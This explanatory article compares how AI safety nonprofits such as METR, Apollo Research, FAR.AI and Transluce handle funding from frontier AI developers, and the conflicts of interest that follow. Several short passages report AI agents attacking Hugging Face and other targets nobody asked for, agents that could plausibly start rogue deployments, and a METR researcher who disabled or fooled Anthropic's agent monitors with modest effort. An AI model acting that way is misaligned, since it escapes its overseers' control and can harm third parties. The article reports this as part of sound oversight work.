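# Policies of AI safety nonprofits on accepting money from frontier developers

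## The kinds of money that reach a safety nonprofit from an AI developer

AI safety nonprofits study the risks of advanced AI without building it for profit. Some test models and investigate incidents, while others do policy research on the industry. Developers are companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI that build the most capable models. They and their employees have money to give and good reasons to want safety research, but they also have a stake in what that research finds. Each nonprofit therefore has to decide whether to take their money, by which routes and on what terms. As of December 2026, policies range from refusing nearly all of it to insisting on payment.

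Much of the argument is about METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Its staff have mostly measured what agents can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently they have also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Some safety nonprofits are third-party evaluators, which are outside organizations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. Others do policy research, which requires much less from developers. These include the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences and the companies behind it.

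An evaluator needs a lot from AI developers. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, but Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model come too late and cover too little. A model can do harm while the developer's own staff are using it, long before release. Safety also depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI software. The behavior arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it.

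Only the developer can give access to that earlier stage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the same problem from the company's side. It explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators, who then publish evidence and conclusions.

Evaluators also need money, mainly to pay staff. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in a forum post that hiring was the main limit on METR's research, and that fundraising limited hiring to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. Developers control the access evaluators need, compete with them for researchers, and could easily fund them too.

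### Six channels

The most direct channel is a fee. In a paid evaluation, the developer pays the evaluator to test its model. Consulting is a looser arrangement in which the developer buys advice or research help. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, does this kind of work and charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*.

A company grant is money that a developer gives without buying a particular piece of work. Clear cases are scarce among the organizations compared below, and the nearest recent example is an investment, which gives the developer shares in return. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical review of evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules, notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025. In November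 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, the case shows that a developer's money can matter even when the model being tested belongs to another developer, since the investor may gain from a harsh verdict on a rival.

Staff donations are gifts from a developer's employees out of their personal wealth, which is often company shares. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates models and builds tools for overseeing them, got 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

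A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and a separate body manages it and chooses the recipients. METR lists the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden among its supporters. Because that body makes the decisions, any one donor has less influence over the recipients, but it can also be harder for outsiders to tell whose money went where.

In-kind support is model access, computing credits or tokens that a developer gives instead of cash. Tokens are the small units of text by which developers meter and bill model use. METR has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An organization without free tokens would have to buy the same usage or do less work.

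The last kind of money, grants from foundations whose wealth includes AI company shares, is the hardest to define. The clearest example of such a foundation is the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a stake in OpenAI. Transluce counts it as a developer because substantially the same people govern it and OpenAI. Other foundations are legally separate from any developer but still grow richer when a developer's value rises. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a cartoon in which a father invests in his children's AI company and his charity then funds the evaluator that tests it.

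### Conflicts, contingent payment and editorial control

Any of these channels can create a conflict of interest, which is a financial or personal tie that could bias an evaluator's judgment or appear to. The appearance matters because readers usually cannot check the judgment themselves. Conflicts can also arise without funding. For example, one evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, as Bak-Coleman notes from METR's own disclosures. AEF-1, a December 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations, requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.

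Contingent payment is payment that depends on what the evaluator finds. It is the crudest way for money to influence a result, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules it out. A flat fee does not depend on the findings, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract next year may still feel some of the same pressure. So may one that takes no fee but hopes the developer will give it access again.

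Transluce refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control, meaning the power to decide what a report says and whether it is published. But a developer can also influence a report without funding it. METR accepts no money from Anthropic, yet Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic was far from dictating the verdict, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

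### What "no money from AI companies" covers

The table shows where six organizations stand on each channel, according to their public policy and funding pages. "Not stated" means that the page contains no rule or disclosure about that channel, and is not evidence that the organization receives money that way. The METR column is based on its "About" page, but METR also has a fuller conflict-of-interest policy.

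| Channel | METR | IAPS | AI Now | Apollo Research | FAR.AI | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid evaluations and consulting | No | No | Not stated | Yes, generally at fair market value | Yes, with developer revenue capped at 10% of the total | Allowed if disclosed; no paid evaluations so far |
| Company grants | No | No | No | No, if it evaluates the company or expects to | Not stated separately; the 10% cap applies | Allowed if disclosed; none in 2025 |
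| Pooled funds | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff donations | No | Not stated; accepts individual donors | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, 38% of 2025 revenue |
| In-kind support | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed; disclosed where used |
| Foundations with AI company shares | Not stated; accepts foundation grants | Not stated; accepts philanthropic grants | Not stated; accepts foundation grants | Not stated | Charities acting for a developer count toward the cap; otherwise not stated | Developer-affiliated foundations count as developers; otherwise not stated |

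METR, IAPS and AI Now all refuse donations from AI companies, but their policies differ in what else they cover. METR also refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses free tokens from several of those companies. IAPS refuses money from all for-profit organizations, not just AI developers. It accepts donations from individuals but does not specify whether an OpenAI engineer could donate. AI Now's rule refers to corporate donors, so strictly speaking it does not cover consulting fees, though AI Now reports that its current funding comes from foundations.

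In 2025, Transluce received no revenue directly from AI developers as organizations, but 38% of its revenue came from their staff. It could truthfully have said that it took no money directly from developers, without mentioning the staff money. Transluce publishes the figure, so readers can judge what effect the staff money might have.

The same words can also cover different practices at one organization over time. In the forum post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of METR's funding. METR no longer allows such donations. Its current statement that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies" has no start date, so it covers both the years when they were allowed and the stricter period since.

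None of the six nonprofits has a general rule on money from a foundation that merely owns shares in a developer (the bottom row of the table). FAR.AI and Transluce come closest, but their policies cover only charities that act on a developer's behalf or share its governance.

### Why the question became urgent in September 2026

Most of this interested mainly people in the field until September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The first step of the plan was for every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but belong to a third party. Amodei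 named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to this step at once. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would be able to publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do likewise (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), and Elon Musk also responded favorably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). By September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites calls by Amodei, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories wanted embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse contingent payment, among other conditions.

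The proposal made evaluators' funding more important because it gave them a new job. Their reports had previously been one piece of evidence about a model, but Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors are backed by a public authority, whereas METR relies on its donors and whatever access a developer chooses to grant. If the public is to rely on evaluators to confirm that a company is keeping its promises, it has reason to ask who pays them.

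Developers have since started to act on the idea. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said evaluators need, among other things, independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed writing embedded evaluators into law. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. METR refuses developers' money, Apollo charges for its work, and a rival developer has invested in Goodfire. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what Altman had promised, though their complaint was about restricted access.

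METR refuses company money but has still been challenged. Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, citing its small staff, its people's social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw whatever authority it had given METR.

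## Refusing payment from developers: METR, IAPS and AI Now

METR, IAPS and AI Now all take no donations from AI companies, and METR explains its reasons most fully. It calls accurate and impartial assessments of companies its highest priority, and says independent funding helps keep its research accurate and lets it pursue the research directions it finds most promising. *Why donate?*, METR's appeal to donors, adds public trust as a reason, saying that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations "independent and trustworthy."

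### Why an evaluator might turn the money down

The accuracy argument applies even if no one would lie for a client, because much of an evaluator's work is judgment, and judgment can drift. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a donor update, summarizes an example. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that those agents could "plausibly" start a small rogue deployment, in which agents operate without any human knowing about it or allowing it, and might have a motive to do so. But it thought they could not hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating.

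To reach that conclusion, METR's staff weighed incident reports, their own challenge tasks and what the companies told them about monitoring. They put little weight on benchmarks of how readily models misbehave. They had to use judgment to choose "plausibly" over "probably" or "conceivably" on that evidence. If the four companies had been paying METR, its staff would have known which word the companies preferred and could have leaned toward it without noticing.

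A funder can also affect which questions an evaluator asks. A developer that buys an evaluation is likely to want its next model tested before release. METR thinks that periodic assessments of a whole company are a much more promising way to assess the risks of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended) than assessments of one model at its public launch. An organization that depended on fees for each model would have found that harder to say and act on. METR also ran a randomized trial which found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them. A company that sells such tools has little reason to commission that study. Still, an evaluator that charges developers could seek other funding for such work, so this is an argument against relying on developers' fees more than against ever charging them.

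The trust argument would hold even if money had no effect on what evaluators find. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report cannot inspect the internal models or the nonpublic information behind it, so they must decide whether to trust METR. Payment from the companies would give them a reason for doubt that METR could not remove by being careful. Developers also benefit from independent evaluators, since a good verdict from a paid evaluator convinces fewer people. When Anthropic set out what it needs from evaluators, it included financial and operational independence from the company they evaluate, alongside the ban on holding that company's equity.

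Refusing money can also make an evaluator less accurate. Barnes wrote in her forum post that developers' arguments that their models are safe are becoming more complex and depend increasingly on training details. To follow those arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work at a developer, so it has to compete for them on pay. Without the money to hire them, even an impartial evaluator could miss flaws they would have spotted.

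The case for refusal is strongest when other donors can replace the developers' money. METR seems to have been in that position by mid-2026. In the progress report, it thanked donors for "generous support" that had helped it hire researchers from top PhD programs, an experienced chief operating officer and others.

### METR's rules on company and staff money

METR's first rule is to take no money from AI companies. In the post, Barnes wrote only that METR had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations. The current statement covers funding of any kind, so it also rules out grants and consulting fees.

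The second rule bars employees of frontier AI companies from donating, and it extends to gifts made "at the direction of" such an employee. METR repeats it on its page at Every.org, a donation platform. The words "at the direction of" appear to cover gifts from donor-advised funds, which wealthy people often use. The donor pays into an account at a charity and later recommends where the money should go, but by then the charity legally owns it, so a ban only on gifts made by employees might miss it. The same words should also cover gifts that a family foundation makes at an employee's request.

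METR's donation pages do not mention former employees of frontier AI companies. On a plain reading, someone who resigned from OpenAI last week could donate, even with most of their wealth still in its shares. METR may be stricter in practice, but the published rule depends on where a donor works now, not on what they own. The pages also do not define "frontier AI company." An engineer at OpenAI is clearly covered, but it is less clear whether one at a chipmaker or cloud provider would be.

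METR also limits the influence that some of the donors it accepts have over its choice of research. Gifts made through Every.org reach METR in batches and unrestricted, so donors cannot tie them to a particular project. METR's funding statement does not specify whether its larger grants from foundations are also unrestricted.

### From a cap to a ban

When Barnes wrote her post in 2025, METR still had its older policy on staff donations, which excluded senior decision-makers and kept the total below half of its funding. In October 2024, METR had won a grant from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, for a joint project with the research organization RAND.

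Excluding senior decision-makers kept METR from taking money from the people who could grant or withdraw its access, and the cap kept it from relying on lab employees for most of its budget. Neither constraint did much about conflicts of interest from share ownership. A junior engineer with stock may also lose money if a harsh assessment hurts the company, and many such engineers could together have supplied 49% of METR's funding. Transluce received 38% of its revenue from Anthropic and OpenAI staff in 2025, a share that METR's old cap would have allowed. Barnes said that METR was open to these gifts but did not say that it had received any.

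METR replaced the cap with the ban at some point between that post and late 2026. Its funding and donation pages don't include a date or a reason for the change. The growing wealth of AI company employees may have contributed by making a 50% cap seem like a weaker safeguard. If the change came late enough, the plan to embed METR inside developers would have been another good reason, but both explanations are guesses.

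The post shows that METR already saw staff donations as a problem when it allowed them. Barnes listed them, along with free model access, as examples of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." METR has since stopped accepting the donations but kept the free access.

### What METR still accepts

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR said that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it nonpublic access and compute credits for evaluation research, although it did not yet have formal arrangements with them. By 2025, according to Barnes, several labs were also giving it ongoing free access for research unrelated to any specific evaluation.

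Some of this support cannot be bought. The Frontier Risk Report required access to the most capable internal models at four companies and private information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its agents. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read much of a model's reasoning. METR could not have run this test without accepting access that only Anthropic could give.

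METR accepts free tokens for models that are already on sale, though it could buy them like any other customer, and its own argument for independent funding suggests that it should. It can spend the money it saves on salaries, so the tokens help its budget much as a donation would. One reason to accept them is that paying full price would send donors' money to the companies METR assesses. METR also discloses the free tokens. But anyone who thinks a cash gift from OpenAI would compromise METR needs to explain why a large gift of tokens does not. Free access may also put pressure on evaluators in ways that cash does not, because a developer can withdraw it at any time.

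METR does sell its services to one customer, the European AI Office, which is the European Commission body that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Under a contract that provides a small part of its income, METR helps the office with its approach and technical methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR also lists the UK government's AI Security Institute among its supporters. So METR accepts payment for expert work as long as the customer is not a company it assesses. A regulator is not a neutral customer either, and a developer facing a fine might complain that METR had helped the regulator work out how to judge it. But the AI Office does not profit when a model passes or fails, and METR's funding rules are meant to keep out that kind of interest.

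### The "reasonable person" test

The funding rules apply to METR as an organization, and its conflict of interest policy covers the people who work on an assessment. METR commits to mitigating their conflicts where possible and to disclosing in its reports any it has not mitigated.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes the policy's test. Staff are to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of it.

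Under this test, METR has to decide how the facts would look to an outsider, not whether anyone was actually biased, which it usually could not know. Both the tie and the size of the person's role count. A researcher with a close friend at Google might cause no concern if they fixed a server for the project, but a good deal if they wrote its conclusions. Because the test is general, it can cover conflicts that nobody thought to list.

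One evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic while assessing it for METR. The AEF-1 checklist covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. METR truthfully answered no, but also disclosed the job talks, which the checklist did not require. Bak-Coleman rightly uses the case to show a loophole in AEF-1.

METR included an evaluator who hoped to be hired by the company. Such a person has an obvious reason not to anger the company, and many reasonable people would trust an assessment less on learning that they had worked on it. Including the evaluator was consistent with METR's policy, which allows unmitigated conflicts as long as METR discloses them. But readers have no way of working out how much to discount the report.

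The test also has no fixed time limit, at least in the wording that Bak-Coleman quotes. Scientific journals often set one, and *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing interests from the 48 months before a paper was submitted. Bak-Coleman points out that METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits a researcher who had left OpenAI to join METR, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. METR may have considered the job and decided that a reasonable outsider would not mind. Many of the people qualified to assess a developer have worked at one, and that experience is part of what makes them useful. But an outsider cannot tell whether METR considered the job at all. A four-year rule would be cruder, but anyone could check whether METR had followed it.

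The main weakness is that METR's own staff decide what a reasonable outsider would think. They know their colleagues and probably trust them, so they may find it hard to imagine a stranger's doubts. One reason for such doubts, which METR has disclosed, is that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks that under the independence rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

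### IAPS and AI Now

IAPS has a shorter policy in two parts. According to its governance page in April 2026, it accepts no funding from for-profit organizations and declines any other funding it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. An outsider with access to its accounts could check the first part, but the second depends on IAPS's own judgment. When IAPS (2025) advised the US government on its AI Action Plan, it mentioned only the vaguer second part, describing itself as an organization that refuses funding that could compromise the integrity of its research.

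The institute's research agenda may explain why it refuses all for-profit money and not only the developers'. Its overview of its work, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, features memos on tightening US export controls on advanced chips and restricting remote access to American computing power. Those proposals could cost chipmakers and cloud providers a lot of money. If IAPS refused only the developers' money, it could still take grants from the companies its proposals could hurt most.

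Unlike METR's rule, the IAPS rule does not bar gifts from developers' employees. IAPS is not a separate legal entity. Its fiscal sponsor is Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit think tank that handles its operations and whose board oversees it. The IAPS policy covers funding for IAPS and contains nothing about what Rethink Priorities may accept for its other work.

Philanthropy funds IAPS instead. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a recommended grant of $2,916,898 for staff salaries, researcher development and other running costs. IAPS does not have to worry about offending a corporate sponsor, but it would presumably struggle if a grantmaker on that scale stopped funding it.

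AI Now has the oldest dated rule of the three. It has operated as an independent organization and refused corporate donors since mid-2022, five years after its founding. The rule was still on its website in November 2026, though in one version AI Now says it does not "currently" take corporate money, which leaves room for a change. AI Now also tries to limit the influence of the foundations that fund it. They generally support its broad goals rather than particular projects, and AI Now says it does not let them dictate its research areas or influence its findings. IAPS has no comparable public statement about its philanthropic funders, beyond its general promise to refuse compromising money.

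AI Now's reasons are also different from METR's. METR wants companies, governments and the public to accept it as an impartial source of evidence, whereas AI Now wants to change the direction of the industry, which it says it aims "to hold accountable." It criticizes the industry for commercial surveillance and for concentrating power in very few companies. Nobody expects AI Now to be neutral about Google, so if it took Google's money, the worry would be that it was avoiding some subject. In November 2026, for example, it published a guest report on AI companies' corporate structure and their accountability to their stated missions, which a developer might well prefer it not to discuss.

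### Refusal without the need for access

Refusing developers' money is simpler for IAPS and AI Now than for METR because most of their work needs nothing that only a developer can supply. Someone studying chip export controls can work from regulations, trade data and interviews with officials. IAPS and AI Now could keep publishing if every AI company stopped talking to them, though they would lose some useful conversations. METR could still test released models without developers' cooperation, but it could not have produced the Frontier Risk Report. Developers can still grant or withdraw the access METR needs for such work, even though it refuses their money.

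METR's refusal of developers' money matters at least as much as IAPS's, because readers have to rely much more on METR's motives. When IAPS argues for a new chip rule, it can lay out its evidence and reasoning, and a skeptical reader can find a weak step without knowing who paid for the work. METR often asks the public to accept conclusions drawn from material that it cannot publish. Refusing company money removes one obvious reason to doubt its motives, even though the developers still control its access.

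The greater risk at a policy institute is that funders will influence which subjects it studies. Readers can check the arguments that IAPS and AI Now publish, but they cannot tell when a report went unwritten because it would have annoyed a sponsor. A ban on corporate money reduces this risk only for corporate donors. A foundation could steer an institute away from a topic just as quietly, so AI Now's promise about its foundations matters almost as much as its ban on corporate donors. That promise is much harder to verify, because tax filings and lists of supporters can help show whether a company gave money but not whether a foundation's preferences affected what the staff chose to study.

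## Charging developers for the work: Apollo Research and FAR.AI

METR's donors pay for its assessments of developers, and the developers get the findings free. Apollo Research and FAR.AI think the developer should pay. Apollo, which launched in London in 2023, tests whether models scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. FAR.AI does a wider range of safety research and tests how easily attackers can get past a model's safeguards. Both recognize that charging a company while judging its product creates a conflict of interest, and they have published quite different rules to limit it.

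### Why charge developers

FAR.AI says it charges developers to avoid "subsidizing private actors." If an evaluator spends $300,000 of donor-funded staff time testing a model before release, donors have paid for something that a very rich company wanted and could easily have bought, and the evaluator has $300,000 less for research that no company would buy. According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies and may advise governments for free. So it objects only to doing free work for companies that profit from it.

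The subsidy argument is more convincing for private advice and debugging than for public assessments of a company. A test that mainly helps the developer find flaws in its product is an ordinary business cost, which donors should not have to cover. But if the test helps the public judge whether to trust the developer, donors have got what they paid for, even if the developer also benefits. Many pre-release tests do both.

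Apollo Research is more concerned with the evaluators, and wants evaluation to become a proper industry, modeled on older and larger ones, in which evaluators get fair pay. Companies already pay the firms that audit their accounts, and nobody expects those firms to rely on donations. Apollo had found it hard to rely on donations, despite large grants such as the $2,178,700 in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo reported an average of nine months of money in reserve and was still looking for philanthropists who would commit seven-figure sums every year. Fundraising took up so much of its leaders' time that technical work and management suffered, and they wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries." Unlike a fixed grant, income from fees grows as developers release more models and need more testing.

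Financial auditing is an awkward precedent, though. Miles Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which develops audits of AI companies, and he treats financial auditing as a warning. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports an exchange in which he argued for an explicit policy on who pays, because the alternative is to drift toward weak standards and money from the audited companies. AVERI itself refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, although it accepts free model credits. Financial auditors also work under rules written by others, and a regulator can punish them for bad work. AI evaluators have little comparable oversight yet. Apollo seems to accept that charging clients is second best, since it plans to do so only until the field reaches "an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising."

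In July 2026 Apollo proposed that outsiders assess whole training runs, not just finished models. According to MINT, Apollo doubted it could sell these assessments to developers as help with debugging. A developer's own engineers are best placed to find the failures they already worry about, while an outsider is most useful for finding those the company has least reason to look for. If Apollo is right, fees can support a lot of useful testing, but someone else may have to pay for the tests developers would rather not have.

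### Apollo's four conflict rules

Apollo generally asks its clients to pay fair market value. In November 2025 it published four accompanying rules. It does not accept contingent payment, so a developer cannot offer a bonus for a favorable report or withhold part of the fee until Apollo clears the model.

Apollo also refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from any organization that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer can pay it only through an evaluation contract. Apollo does not explain why it considers a contract safer than a gift, but there are plausible reasons. A contract sets out a task and a price, and Apollo owes the client nothing more once it has delivered the work. A developer makes a gift because it likes the recipient and can stop if that changes, so the recipient has to keep the developer's general goodwill. An investment would be worse because it would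 make the developer a part owner of its own evaluator.

Charging fair market value protects Apollo's independence as well as its budget. If a test would normally cost $200,000 and a developer pays $2 million for it, most of the payment is a gift. But very few organizations buy or sell tests for scheming, so the market price is hard to know, and outsiders cannot check the contracts.

Staff with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation must stay out of that evaluation. As published, the rule would bar an employee who owned OpenAI shares from helping to evaluate OpenAI, but not from evaluating Anthropic, where a harsh verdict might help OpenAI. The wording also leaves it unclear whether someone hoping for a job at the developer has a "financial interest" in it.

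Finally, Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research or results. Developers often summarize evaluators' findings in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, and a company could quote the most reassuring sentence and drop the caveats. The rule gives Apollo a reason to refuse work when it expects this, but doesn't commit it to do anything if a developer misrepresents its findings afterwards.

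### Apollo becomes a public benefit corporation

Apollo Research began as a project of Rethink Priorities, the think tank that also sponsors IAPS. In its 2023 launch post, Apollo was already considering a for-profit structure. It wrote that trying to maximize profit from auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives" and that, ideally, philanthropic or public money would cover all its costs. Its choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that both made money and increased safety.

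In its first year, Apollo Research built deception tests under contract for the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). By the end of 2024, its income included contracts with frontier developers. An Apollo foundation had gained nonprofit status in the United States by then, and Apollo expected to leave its sponsor within months.

Apollo Research (2026) announced on January 20 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also thought that safety research was far behind where it needed to be and required a much larger effort, and it expected safety to become a large market that it wanted to help shape.

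Apollo named its investors but not the amount they put in. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and nine others joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. No frontier developer is on the list, so the round fits Apollo's rule against investments from organizations it evaluates. However, EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes that investor as a nonprofit working on catastrophic risks and AI welfare, and lists Anthropic's Series A and Series B among its past investments. If Macroscopic still holds those shares, one of Apollo's part-owners gains when Anthropic's value rises, and Apollo has tested several of Anthropic's models. This may not matter much in practice, because Macroscopic's mission gives it reasons to want honest tests, but Apollo's published rules do not address this kind of link.

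As a safeguard, the company reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board is that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Mission directors have one of three seats now and would have two of six later, so the other directors can outvote them if the board decides by simple majority. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards. The company also had an outside firm value the nonprofit's intellectual property and bought it at that price. Without the valuation, investors might have got donor-funded research at a discount.

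The biggest change is that Apollo now has owners who can make money from it. Losing a client reduces any evaluator's income, but if the evaluator is a company, its shares may also lose value. Investors in a startup often get their money back when a larger company buys it, and AI developers are plausible buyers for a firm that specializes in AI safety. Apollo has not suggested that it would sell to one, but a nonprofit has no shareholders who could profit from such a sale.

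Apollo's new form also complicates the case for charging developers, which was partly that charity should not subsidize private companies. Apollo expects philanthropy to keep supporting its governance work and some of its research, but those donors are now giving to an organization with shareholders. They may still get good value, especially if they restrict their grants to work that no client would buy.

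### Selling products alongside evaluations

Apollo raised the money to build products. By May 2026 it had developed Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). One part blocks an agent's undesirable actions as they happen or steers the agent back on track. Another lets a company review its agents' past actions and analyze their failures.

In the January announcement, Apollo said it would prioritize customers at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which could include the developers whose models it tests. None of its four rules clearly covers this case, since a software subscription is neither a grant nor an investment. Financial auditors were similarly conflicted when they sold other services to the companies they audited. Since 2002, after the Enron scandal, US law has barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to those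 companies, because an auditor with a lucrative second contract has more to lose from a harsh audit. Apollo could adopt a similar rule, or at least disclose which developers buy its software.

Selling products could also bias Apollo's judgment in the other direction. A company that sells protection against misbehaving agents benefits when people fear them, so a skeptic could accuse Apollo of exaggerating the danger as easily as of playing it down.

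In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, defends the strategy by arguing that some kinds of work serve both profit and safety. A company that wants to stop its agents leaking secrets needs much the same monitoring as one that wants to catch a scheming agent, and customers supply evidence about real failures that a research group would struggle to get. Hobbhahn concedes that a business can get "pulled sideways" toward short-term profit and that many parts of safety research would not benefit from having to make money. A commenter on the LessWrong copy worried instead that monitors might mainly make AI reliable enough for companies to use more of it. Even if Apollo is right that its products make AI safer, it could still have a conflict of interest when it tests a customer's model.

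There is little sign so far that products have displaced evaluations. Apollo said in May that evaluations had become its second priority, but it made that choice for research reasons. It had decided to focus on how scheming arises, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

### FAR.AI's 10% cap

FAR.AI, which is still a nonprofit, caps revenue from for-profit developers, or from charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of its total annual revenue. Its leaders must approve every paid engagement, and it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical.

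The cap is 10% of total revenue, including the developers' money, so FAR.AI can take at most $1 from developers for every $9 it receives from other sources. With $9 million from other sources, for example, it can take up to $1 million from developers.

FAR.AI has promised to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, but its policy page does not include a figure. Its 2024 tax filing, which the nonprofit-data site Siviq reproduces, shows total revenue of $24,293,765, so the cap would have allowed about $2.4 million from developers. All earned revenue came to $429,091, or 1.8% of the total, so consulting for developers brought in at most that much, less than a fifth of what the cap would have allowed. Some of the $23.3 million in contributions could also have come from developers, since the filing does not break them down by donor.

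A cap of this kind rises and falls with donations. FAR.AI's revenue had been about $8.1 million in 2023, so its allowance tripled in a year without any change in policy. If its other income fell from $9 million to $4.5 million, the most it could take from developers would fall from $1 million to $500,000. That would strain the budget, but it would stop developers from replacing lost donations when an evaluator would be most tempted to depend on them.

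### What FAR.AI's non-disclosure agreements hide

FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights from its paid work as long as they do not reveal confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that would have restricted that right. It will withhold a finding, such as an unfixed security flaw, to prevent clear harm, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

These are good commitments, but how much they protect depends on what each contract defines as confidential. FAR.AI also signs non-disclosure agreements and may assign a project's intellectual property to the client. It acknowledges that, as a result, it often cannot comment on these projects, such as its tests of pre-release models. The public may never learn how a model did in those tests, what FAR.AI recommended, or whether the developer followed the advice, which clients are free to reject. FAR.AI may go to an oversight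 body if the situation warrants it, but the agreements can still limit what it tells the public.

FAR.AI refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models, and it publishes unflattering results about them. In July 2026, it announced on its *News* page a comparison in which breaking the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, while those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were not broken. If a developer ignored a warning and released an unsafe model, FAR.AI could test the released version and publish the flaw, but it might not be able to reveal that the developer already knew about it. If the developer only used the model internally, there would be no public version to test.

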